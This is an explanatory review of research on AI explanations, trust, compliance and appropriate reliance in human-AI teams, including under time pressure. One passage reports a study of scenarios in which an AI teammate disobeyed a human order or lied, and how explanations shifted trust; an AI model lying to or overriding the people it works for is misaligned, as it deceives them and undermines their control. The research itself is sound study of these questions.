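# Explainable AI, trust and decisions in human-AI teams under time pressure

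## What explanation, trust and time pressure mean in a human-AI team

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make AI systems' outputs understandable to the people who use them. In a human-AI team, a person and an AI system work on the same task, and usually the system recommends and the person decides. In this setting, an explanation is information about why the system made a recommendation. For more than a decade, computer scientists and human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) have been testing whether explanations help people decide when to follow an AI. In much of that testing, people could take as long as they liked, which they could not do in an emergency room or a cockpit.

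In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues had people search an on-screen maze for buried treasure while simulated drones flew over it taking noisy sensor readings. A green line on the map marked the route the system recommended. Suppose a player is halfway along it when new readings come in and the line moves to another corridor. The old route stays on the map in grey, and a message gives the average number of moves each path will take to find a target, say 6 for the new one and 11 for the old. The player can turn round or carry on. Average times per move in the experiment ran from about 1.3 to 3.4 seconds, so any effect the message has on the player must come quickly. Luebbers and colleagues call such a message a justification, meaning an explanation that is given when the advice departs from what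 the person expects and is meant to persuade them to follow it.

The message is meant to help the player understand what the system is doing. Understanding should raise the player's trust, trust should lead the player to comply (to act as the system recommends), and complying should lead to a better decision. Any of these steps can fail independently of the others. A player with two seconds may notice only that the line has moved. Another may read the sentence and feel reassured while understanding nothing about the sensors, and a third may trust the system and still press on because the old goal is two squares away. An explanation that makes people comply more will improve their decisions when the AI is right and worsen them when it is wrong, so it matters a great deal whether people can tell when the AI is right.

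### Where the idea came from

The chain owes much to a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military's research funder. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) date its design to 2015 and the research to 2017–2021. Neural networks had become very good at classifying images and choosing actions, but users got no explanation of how they did it. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 progress report by Gunning and Aha, describes eleven teams building systems that could explain themselves and a twelfth working on the psychology of explanation.

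That last team modelled what an explanation does. The user receives a recommendation and an explanation. The explanation informs the user's mental model, which is their working idea of how the system behaves. The mental model and the recommendation together help or hurt the user's performance, and the whole process produces trust, which may be appropriate or inappropriate. The simpler chain omits two features of DARPA's account. It puts trust before the decision, whereas DARPA's model makes trust partly a result of how the work goes. It also leaves out the programme's aim of appropriate trust, which includes knowing when to doubt the system.

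Human-factors researchers had been working on a neighbouring idea, which they call transparency: how much a display reveals of an automated system's reasoning, plans and uncertainty. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, sets out an influential version that Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. It adapts Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean and projects what will happen next. Chen's model asks what a display must supply so that an operator can do the same for an automated agent:

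- Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and proposed action, for instance "change to convoy path recommended".
- Level 2 adds the reasoning, such as dense fog on the present route.
- Level 3 adds the projected outcome, with its likelihood of success and the uncertainty around it.

The levels seem cumulative, and experimenters have mostly built them that way. But Bhaskara reports that, according to Chen and colleagues, an operator in a time-sensitive situation may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, without the reasons given at level 2.

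The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which a US expert committee wrote with military operations in mind, raises a similar doubt. The committee distinguished display transparency, a real-time view of what the system is doing, from explainability, a backward-looking account of the logic behind an action or recommendation. It expected people in fast-moving, time-constrained settings to base their decisions mainly on the display. Explanations would mostly improve the person's mental model and so help with later decisions, but would also affect the current decision when there was time to review them. These were judgements, not experimental results, and the committee listed the timing of transparency among its open research questions.

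Calling an AI a teammate also raises what people expect of it. People want a tool to work, but the National Academies committee noted that they expect a teammate to anticipate their needs, back them up and tell them how its share of the task is going, so an unexplained change of route is a bigger failing in a teammate than in a tool.

### Forms of explanation

The quickest form to read is a confidence score. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024)

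In one experiment, people chose between uncrewed vehicles for a mission, and some of them saw whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. Other systems give a percentage or odds. It is arguable whether this counts as explanation. A score shows how likely the advice is to be right but not why, so the 2024 experiment treated confidence and transparency as separate things. However, people use both for the same purpose, and a score takes almost no time to read.

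Feature highlights mark the parts of the input that most influenced the output, such as words in a text or regions of a picture. On a picture they form a heatmap, or saliency map. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a child who has seen only big dogs and mistakes a very small one for a rat. If the AI advises "dog" and highlights the distinguishing part of the picture, the child can check the claim and learn something about dogs. Search teams also use "heatmap" for a probability map, which is coloured by the system's estimate of how likely a target is to be at each place. It looks like a saliency map but describes the terrain rather than what influenced the model.

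Example-based explanations show similar past cases beside the new one. For example, a new chest X-ray might appear next to earlier X-rays with and without a collapsed lung. The person has to examine and compare the cases.

A counterfactual explanation gives the reason a system produced one output rather than the one a person expected. The treasure-hunt message is an example because it compares the new path with the old one. To produce such an explanation, the system needs an estimate of what the person expected. Luebbers and colleagues used a simple proxy, the last route the system had recommended.

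Written explanations from AI systems predate language models, which have made them easy to produce. Early expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program, could print the chain of rules behind a conclusion, whereas language models produce fluent paragraphs. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long textual explanations if they are plausible, without examining their accuracy or logic. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, point out that an explanation can also oversimplify or misdescribe the decision behind it, so right advice may come with a wrong explanation, or the reverse.

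### Trust and behaviour

Much of this research adopts John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, asking people to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree with statements such as "I can trust the system". Compliance is a behaviour, which Luebbers and colleagues measured as the percentage of a player's moves that matched the recommendation.

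Trust and reliance can occur separately. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but follows the advice because it seems the best option available. A customer may also trust the adviser but reject a particular proposal. Time pressure is another reason to follow advice without trusting its source, since working out an alternative takes time. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction, defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice.

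*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of r = .425 between people's questionnaire answers about relying on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. That accounts for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so researchers who find higher trust scores have learned rather little about what people will do.

Trust can also grow without understanding. Drawing on Lee and See, the National Academies committee described three ways an explanation can lead to trust. It may make a person feel safe, or it may sound right for the domain, as when a system "talks like a pilot". The person follows the underlying reasoning only in the third way, which the committee warned takes time and may be too demanding for a typical user. Under time pressure, trust probably develops more often in the first two ways.

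When describing behaviour, overreliance means following incorrect advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Human-factors writers often call these misuse and disuse. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not.

The older literature on alarms uses two of these words, compliance and reliance, in a narrower sense. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert sounds, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting while there is none. A baggage screener complies by opening a bag because the scanner beeped, and relies by waving a bag through because it didn't. In research on AI advice, both would count as following the system.

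### Measuring appropriate reliance

The plain compliance rate includes every case in which the person would have done the same thing unadvised. To remove those cases, Schemmer and colleagues ask for an answer before the advice appears and another one after it. They then look only at cases where the first answer and the advice disagreed, and compute two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice.
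- Relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each. The invented counts below are for two groups that each make 100 yes-or-no decisions, with the same first answers and the same advice. One group sees only the advice, and the other also sees an explanation.

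| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Final answer right (advice alone) | Final answer right (with explanation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 14 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | | 100 | 79 | 79 |

With advice alone, relative AI reliance is 15/25, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 14/20, or 70%. With the explanation, relative AI reliance rises to 20/25, or 80%, and relative self-reliance falls to 9/20, or 45%. Final accuracy is 79% in both groups, but compliance rises from 76% to 86% because the group with the explanation follows five more pieces of right advice and five more pieces of wrong advice. Measuring only compliance would therefore make the explanation look like a success, while measuring only accuracy would hide its effect on reliance.

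The table also shows why two studies can report different rates of overreliance from the same behaviour. In an older way of counting, the rate is the share of all wrong advice that people ended up agreeing with, which for the first group is 11 of 25 cases, or 44%. The ratios exclude the five cases where the person and the AI were wrong together, because the AI changed nobody's mind there, so the rate is 6 of 20, or 30%.

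Real studies have found different patterns. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the reviews the researchers chose. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.59% to 38.87%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance hardly changed, from 71.87% to 69.45%. Trust also hardly changed, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so behaviour shifted without a matching shift in attitude. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a pattern closer to the invented table, in which explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance.

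A single score for appropriate reliance can hide whether people are able to tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the experiment gave no evidence that explanations helped them distinguish right advice from wrong.

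The ratios can be calculated only if people give an answer before they see the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure. It is a poor match for decisions under time pressure, because a person with only seconds to decide normally sees the problem and the advice together. Asking for an answer first may also change the behaviour being studied. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, cite earlier work in which it reduced overreliance. The treasure hunt recorded no choice before the advice, so its main measures of behaviour were compliance and the number of treasures found.

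The kind of errors an AI makes also limits how well anyone can score. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern people can learn to spot, from random errors, which don't. When errors are random, the best policy is to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the AI. Someone who always follows a more accurate AI will then score zero on relative self-reliance, even though they are deciding as well as anyone could. When people have only a few seconds to decide, errors they could have caught with more time may be effectively random.

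### Kinds of search and kinds of time limit

Many experiments on AI advice don't involve searching. In some, participants judge hotel reviews. In Swaroop and colleagues' study, they solve logic puzzles to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. Applying these results to search takes some care, partly because searches differ in how easily a person can check the AI's recommendation.

When someone searches an image, such as an X-ray or an aerial photograph, the whole scene is available from the start. The AI can mark a spot for the person to look at. Researchers score this kind of task with signal detection measures, which distinguish between the ability to tell targets from non-targets and a general readiness to say "yes".

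A person searching terrain moves through it and sees only part of it at a time. Every step uses time or turns and changes what is within reach, and new readings keep changing the system's advice. If the system predicts a target under a distant square, the searcher can often check only by going there. The searcher then has to rely more on the explanation, because the evidence is out of sight.

Gunning and Aha describe an intelligence analyst whose job is to search for information. An AI system picks items of interest out of a vast collection of images, video and text, but many of its picks are false alarms. The analyst decides which items to report and which to pursue. Checking an item means reading or watching it and judging whether it supports a hypothesis, which can easily take longer than reading the AI's reasons for picking it.

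Experimenters have also limited people's time in different ways. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* set a 25-second deadline for the decision in each of 200 missions. Such a deadline affects only people who would otherwise have taken longer, so 25 seconds may be tight for a hard mission but generous for an easy one. People also can't carry unused time over to the next mission.

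A limit on total time works differently, because each second spent on one explanation leaves less time for later cases. Swaroop and colleagues combined the two kinds of limit. One timer counted down the session, which was four 5-minute blocks in their first experiment and one 20-minute block in their second, and another put pressure on people to finish each puzzle within a set time. Participants had to treat as many aliens as they could and treat them correctly, so skimming an explanation could be a sensible way to save time.

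The treasure hunt limited players to 60 turns per round. Reading a message used none of them, so a player could have studied each justification for half a minute without losing a turn. Players still moved within seconds, perhaps because the game felt easy, or perhaps because crowd workers are paid by the task and wanted to start the next one. A turn limit penalizes wrong moves but not slow ones. If time pressure means a time limit that makes people decide sooner than they otherwise would, these players were not under time pressure, even though they decided quickly.

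## Whether explanations raise trust

AI explanations have mostly had small effects on trust, even when people had time to read them, and in some experiments the explanations lowered trust.

### How a reason could raise trust

An explanation may make an AI easier to predict. A driver who knows that a route planner avoids fog can guess what it will do on a foggy morning. The National Academies committee counted predictability as part of transparency, and defined predictability to include the system's planned actions, their likely consequences and its ability to perform in future situations. Trust gained this way should follow the AI's actual reliability, because someone who can predict a system can also predict where it will fail. This requires that the explanation is accurate and that the person learns from it.

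Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested how well people predict an AI's decisions from its explanations. They showed 183 people 24 plates of food, gave them the true fat content of each, and asked what a simulated AI would decide about it. The AI explained its decisions with four similar plates for half of the plates, and with a list of the ingredients it had recognized for the other half. People predicted the AI correctly 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. They would have scored about 75% by ignoring the explanations and always predicting the true answer, because the AI was right that often. People still trusted the AI slightly more when it showed example plates (3.55 out of 5, against 3.40 for ingredient lists), even though the examples did not help them predict it any better.

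The reasons an AI gives can also be evidence of its competence. Buçinca and colleagues listened to 11 people think aloud as they judged plates of food with an AI's help. One thought that an AI which had correctly recognized a steak probably "knows more about steak fat than I do". This sort of trust tracks the AI's reliability to the extent that people can check its reasons. Anyone can see whether there is a steak on the plate, and people have good reason to doubt an AI that mistakes beets for bacon. When they can't see the evidence, as with a target in a distant corridor, a wrong reason can make the AI look as competent as a right one would.

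A third possibility is that giving a reason makes an odd action less alarming. A drone that turns back without warning looks broken, but it may not if it sends a message about new sensor readings. In the think-aloud sessions, people who found an error understandable for an AI showed less distrust afterwards, while errors that seemed inconsistent with earlier ones damaged trust more. Such reassurance is deserved only if the reason is true, but a faulty sensor could trigger the same message as a working one, and a person in a hurry can seldom tell the difference.

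Finally, people may take the mere presence of reasons as a sign of quality. Another participant took the four example plates as proof that the AI "had data backing it up". This kind of trust doesn't depend on how reliable the system is, since a poor system can display pictures, links or paragraphs as easily as a good one.

### Cues around AI search answers

In AI search, researchers can isolate the effect of displayed cues on trust by showing people the same answer with and without them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, did this in March and April 2024 with 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers written by Google's AI search feature, now called AI Overviews, to nine queries, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. The researchers kept the wording of each answer the same and varied only what appeared with it. Participants rated how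 accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a 7-point scale, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score.

| What participants saw | Compared with | Difference in trust |
|---|---|---|
| References with links | Plain AI answer | +0.09 |
| General explanation of AI search | Plain AI answer | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Highlighting of certain and uncertain statements | Plain AI answer | −0.16 |
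| One bad reference | All references valid | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Only uncertain statements highlighted | Both kinds highlighted | −0.34 |
| Few users found AI answers helpful | Most users found them helpful | −0.21 |

References show where a reader can check a claim, not how the model arrived at it, so they are not quite explanations. Li and Aral found that references raised trust by less than a tenth of a point, whether or not the links were sound. On three of seven pages, they replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, and trust hardly changed. People with references spent about six seconds longer on each page than people without, but Li and Aral found no sign that they noticed the bad links.

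This was a mild test, with only one bad link per page. An error in one of Google's own answers provided a harsher test. The answer, about how governments fight inflation, included higher spending and lower tax rates, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding the references still raised people's trust in that answer.

Highlighting could in principle show which statements are reliable. Li and Aral highlighted statements in green if they had valid references and in orange if the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. They conclude that highlighting lowers trust whichever colours appear, but their averages suggest that the loss came mainly from answers with orange alone. Trust in those answers was 0.34 lower than in answers with both colours. If people saw the two versions about equally often, the orange-only version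 accounts for nearly all of the average loss of 0.16. People had good reason to doubt the orange statements, but both versions had identical wording, so trust in an answer also depended on whether the green was shown.

The researchers told some people that between 65% and 95% of users had found the AI's information helpful, and told others that between 5% and 35% had. They made up these percentages by drawing them at random. The low percentages reduced trust more than twice as much as references raised it.

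The general explanation described how AI search works and its advantages and limitations. It had no effect on trust on average, although trust rose among people who had never used generative AI. It gave no reason for any particular answer, so it was more like a product description than an explanation an AI teammate would give during a task.

### Reasoning from a language model

Many language models now reason in text before they answer, and their makers show users some of that text. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied how seeing this text affects people who have knowledge the model lacks. They ran an experiment with 752 participants and preregistered it, recording their plans before they collected data.

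Participants played hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula weighted these scores to determine whether hiring the candidate was the right decision. Personality fit carried the most weight (1.5, against 1.2 for experience and 1 for education). The researchers never gave the personality score to the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also hid it from participants for the first 20 candidates. For the last 20, they showed participants the score and told them that the AI didn't have it.

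Participants and the AI had ten past hiring decisions to learn from. In each round, a participant decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. Participants received no feedback between rounds.

The three groups, of about 250 people each, saw different things while the AI worked. The first saw a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". The second read brief reasoning with one argument, for instance that the firm had turned down someone with the same experience and much better education. The third read a longer version with three such arguments.

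| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, personality fit hidden | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, personality fit known | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy once personality fit was known (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

When participants had the same information as the AI, seeing its reasoning raised their agreement with it by one or two points, and the increase for the brief version was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). The increase was about four points when participants knew more than the AI and had more reason to overrule it. Three arguments were no more persuasive than one, which is consistent with the presence of reasons mattering more than their content.

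Chen and colleagues describe the result as crowding out. Once people had information about personality fit that the AI lacked, they should have relied on the AI less, and every group did. But agreement with the AI fell by 11.5 points without reasoning, compared with 8.7 points with the brief version and 9.0 with the extensive one. For people who saw reasoning, the accuracy gain from private knowledge was also about 11% to 18% smaller. Some of that difference may come from the first phase, where the reasoning had slightly improved accuracy and so left less to gain.

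The word "trust" in the paper's title overstates what the study measured. Participants answered a trust questionnaire only before the task, so the outcome Chen and colleagues call trust is agreement with the AI, which is much closer to compliance. A participant could find an argument about one candidate convincing without thinking any better of the AI in general.

The reasoning was also tidier than a model's raw reasoning. Chen and colleagues had thought the hesitations and self-corrections in raw reasoning might help people judge when the AI was unsure, but the text was too long to use, so they had a model condense it. They asked for three reasons supporting the decision in the extensive version, and ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide" in the brief one. The brief argument about the rejected applicant, for example, left out that the firm had hired someone with the same education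 and even less experience. The experiment therefore tested one-sided arguments. These may still be a fair model of the abbreviated reasoning that commercial chatbots show users, but the experiment didn't test the effect of showing real doubts.

Participants did not have to hurry either. The decision buttons stayed locked for five seconds at each stage to discourage snap judgements, yet people still leaned towards the AI when they saw its reasons. Professional experience may not protect people either. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, in which recommendations with explanations could lead to worse decisions than recommendations without them.

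### Reasons from an AI teammate

An AI teammate acts as well as advises, so people may want to know why it did something they never asked for. In *I know this looks bad, but I can explain* (Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues, 2024), 156 people responded online to scenarios in which a human or AI teammate had done something questionable and either did or did not explain it. An explanation increased trust in the AI when it had disobeyed a human's order, but reduced trust when it had lied. Participants' gender and ethical outlook also affected their judgements.

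An explanation may give disobedience an innocent reason, such as a danger that the AI saw and the person giving the order missed. After a lie, it may only confirm that the deception was deliberate, and it comes from a source the person has just learned to doubt. Participants were reacting to described events, so their responses may not match how people would treat a teammate that had just disobeyed them in a burning building. Emergency teams often form on the spot, and *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes the provisional "swift trust" that people then have to rely on, with little history to weigh against a refusal.

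Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels*, found that people trusted an AI agent less when it explained more, even though it had done nothing wrong. In the study, 44 people, most with some background in information technology, set up small simulated computer networks with an AI teammate. The person connected the cables and the AI configured the devices. A researcher played the AI from a script. Each person worked once with an agent that only announced when it was starting and finishing a task, and once with an agent that also opened a window showing its commands and explained why it was using them.

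Participants trusted the more explainable agent less, scoring it 1.77 out of 5 against 1.96 for the less explainable one (p = 0.04). They also rated it as less competent, at 1.67 against 1.84. Their reported understanding of the agent's actions did not differ significantly between the two. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that the extra messages may have overloaded people during the task. Only 14% of participants asked either agent for further explanation, so most seem to have had as much as they wanted.

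The questionnaire may account for part of the difference. One of its three trust items was "I did not feel the need to monitor the autonomous agent's actions", and a window full of commands encourages people to monitor the agent. The scores are also strangely low. On a scale where 1 meant strong disagreement, averages below 2 mean that people thought both agents untrustworthy and incompetent, which is hard to explain for an agent that followed a tested script. If the answers were coded in reverse, the finding would reverse too. With 44 people and a difference of a fifth of a point, the result gives some reason to doubt that more explanation always brings more trust, but it probably doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

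### How mixed the findings are

Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reviewed experiments published between January 2023 and June 2025. They kept 33 of 1,565 articles, and 20 of those dealt with explainability, far more than dealt with any other design feature. Several of the 20 found that explanations raised trust and reliance, particularly when heatmaps helped people with complex visual tasks. In others, trust did not improve, people worked more slowly, or several explanations at once increased mental load. The review groups the studies by theme without pooling their results, so it gives no average effect.

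Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what researchers count as trust. Twelve of the 33 papers gave no definition, and the other 21 based theirs on nine different sources. Three of the experiments also measured trust differently. Li and Aral measured how credible people found a piece of text, Chen and colleagues measured how often people agreed with a recommendation, and Hauptman and colleagues measured, in part, whether people felt they could stop watching. An explanation could easily raise one of these and lower another.

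### Whether a questionnaire can stand in for behaviour

Abramson and colleagues found that 24 of the 33 studies measured trust only by asking people about it. Seven combined questionnaires with another kind of measure, and two used only behaviour. This matters because trust scores do not reliably predict what people do.

Buçinca and colleagues tested this with a second version of their food experiment. This time 102 people made the decision themselves, judging whether a plate's fat content was above a given level. Some worked without the AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw its explanations as well. Those who saw explanations trusted the AI more than those who saw only recommendations (3.56 against 3.17 out of 5). That comparison is shaky, because the recommendation-only group was so small and the analysis seems to have treated each person's repeated ratings as independent.

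The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is more reliable because the same people saw both. They trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (3.68) than when it showed example plates (3.44), and 63% preferred the ingredient lists. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either. When it was wrong, they reached the correct answer 63% of the time with example plates and 48% of the time with ingredient lists. A designer who chose based on the questionnaire would have picked the explanation that led to more overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

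People who only had to predict the AI's answer trusted it more with example plates, while people who had to judge the food themselves trusted it more with ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this difference to attention, because predicting the AI from its explanation requires studying the explanation, while someone judging a plate can just glance at the explanation. Most of the people who thought aloud preferred the example plates, like those in the prediction task, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them read more closely. Trust ratings from a task that demands careful reading may therefore be a poor guide to how people will feel about the same explanation when they have only seconds to read it.

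Researchers reported on AIhub, a website about AI research, that most participants in their user study thought the parts of the input highlighted by an explanation method were helpful. Yet people shown the highlights made worse decisions.

Trust scores predict some behaviour. Li and Aral found that people with more trust in an AI search answer clicked more and spent less time on the page. These relationships are statistically reliable in a sample of thousands, but one extra point of trust went with only about one second less on the page, and trust accounted for roughly 0.1% of the variation in time. People who skim an answer may also trust it more because they have looked at it less.

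A broader questionnaire may do better. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a comparison of several explanation methods, combined questions about a system's transparency, its usability and how easily a person could work through its reasoning themselves. The combined score correlated with both trust and performance, but the researchers worked out the scale after seeing their data, so it needs testing on new people. This correlation is also compatible with Buçinca and colleagues' findings, because people who understand a system well may both rate it highly and perform well with it, even if the explanation most people prefer leaves them worse at catching the system's errors. Trust and compliance also diverged in the treasure hunt.

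## How explanations change choices: persuasion and checking

An explanation can persuade people to accept more of an AI's advice, whether or not it is right. It can also help them check the advice, so that they accept more of it when it is right and less when it is wrong.

### What persuasion and checking are worth

Suppose a person receives 100 yes-or-no recommendations from an AI, of which 80 are right, and accepts 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The person makes 56 correct decisions by accepting right recommendations and 10 more by rejecting wrong ones, since the opposite of a wrong yes-or-no answer is right, for a score of 66. The table shows what happens when an explanation persuades the person or helps them check, with this AI and with one that is right only 30 times in 100.

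| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Score, AI right 80 times | Score, AI right 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 66 | 56 |
| Persuasion | 90% | 70% | 78 | 48 |
| Checking | 90% | 30% | 86 | 76 |

The effect of persuasion follows a simple rule. Let p be the AI's accuracy, N the number of cases and d the rise in acceptance. Persuasion adds d × p × N correct decisions, because people accept right advice that they would have rejected. It also adds d × (1 − p) × N errors, because they accept more wrong advice too. Subtracting the errors from the gains leaves:

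change in score = d × (2p − 1) × N

With the better AI, persuasion adds 0.2 × 0.6 × 100, or 12, correct decisions. With the poor one, the change is 0.2 × (−0.4) × 100, or 8 fewer. When the AI is right exactly half the time, persuasion makes no difference. Checking that moves the two rates by d in opposite directions adds d × N correct decisions however accurate the AI is, so it adds 20 in both columns.

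Many explanations probably both persuade people and help them check the advice. If an explanation raises acceptance of right advice by a and acceptance of wrong advice by b, the persuasion part is the average, (a + b)/2, and the checking part is half the difference, (a − b)/2. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, highlighting words raised acceptance of right advice by about 9.3 percentage points and of wrong advice by 2.4 when the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. The persuasion part is therefore about 5.9 points and the checking part about 3.4, though the checking part is small enough to be due to chance.

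The rule assumes that persuasion raises both acceptance rates equally, but it may not, because persuasion can only work on advice that people would otherwise reject. Without an explanation, the person in the example rejects 34 of the better AI's recommendations, 24 of which are right. If an explanation persuaded the person to accept half of the 34, regardless of quality, it would add 12 correct decisions and 5 errors. The score would then rise to 73 instead of 78. The better people already are at spotting bad advice, the less they gain from persuasion.

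### Evidence of persuasion

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with an AI that was right 73% of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, as would be expected if explanations persuade people to follow the AI's advice whether or not it is correct. With an AI this accurate, the loss on wrong advice would have to reach about 17 points to cancel the gain.

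*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared decisions people made with a language model's predictions alone, with a neutral explanation added, or with an explanation written to be mildly or extremely persuasive. The hypothesis was that persuasive language would raise reliance and lower accuracy. Narrative explanations did raise reliance on both right and wrong predictions, but accuracy did not change.

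Wright describes research in which evaluators screened real innovation proposals submitted to a social-impact competition. A language model's recommendations improved their decisions when it gave no reasons. When it added a narrative explanation, the evaluators followed its advice more but did not decide any better, and they became less likely to challenge it when it was wrong. In Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring experiment, reading the AI's reasoning also made people agree with it more, even when they had information the AI lacked.

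In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied why explanations persuade. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, and then to decide again after seeing an AI's advice. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make its advice right only half the time.

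After the task, participants rated the AI's transparency, competence and responsibility for the outcome. Those who rated it more transparent were more likely to abandon their own answer for the AI's advice, both when the advice was right and they had been wrong, and when the advice was wrong and they had been right. The two associations were almost identical, with coefficients of 0.174 and 0.173.

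The association between perceived transparency and following wrong advice (0.173) is the sum of two opposing associations. Among people with the same views of the AI's competence and responsibility for the outcome, those who found it more transparent followed less wrong advice (−0.255). But people who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible, and people with those views followed more wrong advice (+0.428).

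This is weaker evidence than an experiment on trust and responsibility would be. Participants gave their ratings after all twelve decisions, so someone who had often deferred to the AI may have called it competent and responsible for that reason. The researchers randomized only the explanations, which correlated weakly with helpful changes of mind (0.039) and harmful ones (0.105). The advice itself did some harm, since across both groups people switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once per twelve cars and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

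### Making an answer cheaper to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. On this view, it hardly matters whether an explanation describes the AI's reasoning faithfully. For example, highlighted words in a hotel review may show exactly what influenced the model and still leave the reader unsure whether the review is fake. A sentence from a trusted encyclopedia, however, can settle a factual question even if the AI reached its answer some other way.

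Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to what computer scientists call a certificate, which is evidence that makes the solution to a hard problem quick to check. One such problem is whether the points in a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may take an enormous search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. Similarly, finding a way through a maze may mean trying every dead end, while checking a drawn route only means following it.

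A drawn route that reaches the exit proves there is a way through. If the route runs into a wall, the explanation is wrong, but there may still be another route. The person then has to solve the maze themselves, though they have learned not to accept the AI's answer without checking it.

Fok and Weld tabulated 29 combinations of study and task to test their argument against published work. They looked for complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. They judged that explanations let people verify the AI's recommendation in five of the 29, including mazes and trivia questions, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three people also achieved it with just the AI's recommendations and confidence scores, so the explanations may have added nothing.

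This split is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing each study's results. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard, because an explanation could greatly reduce overreliance and still leave the team less accurate than the AI alone.

The maze experiments test the idea most directly, because the researchers varied how much effort checking took. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The researchers proposed that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. Others had attributed overreliance to cognitive biases or misplaced trust.

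In easy mazes, explanations made little difference to overreliance, since solving the maze took about as little effort as checking the AI's answer. In hard mazes, following a highlighted route took much less effort than finding one, and people who saw the route accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw only the AI's answer. Overreliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to understand and how much money people could earn by being right.

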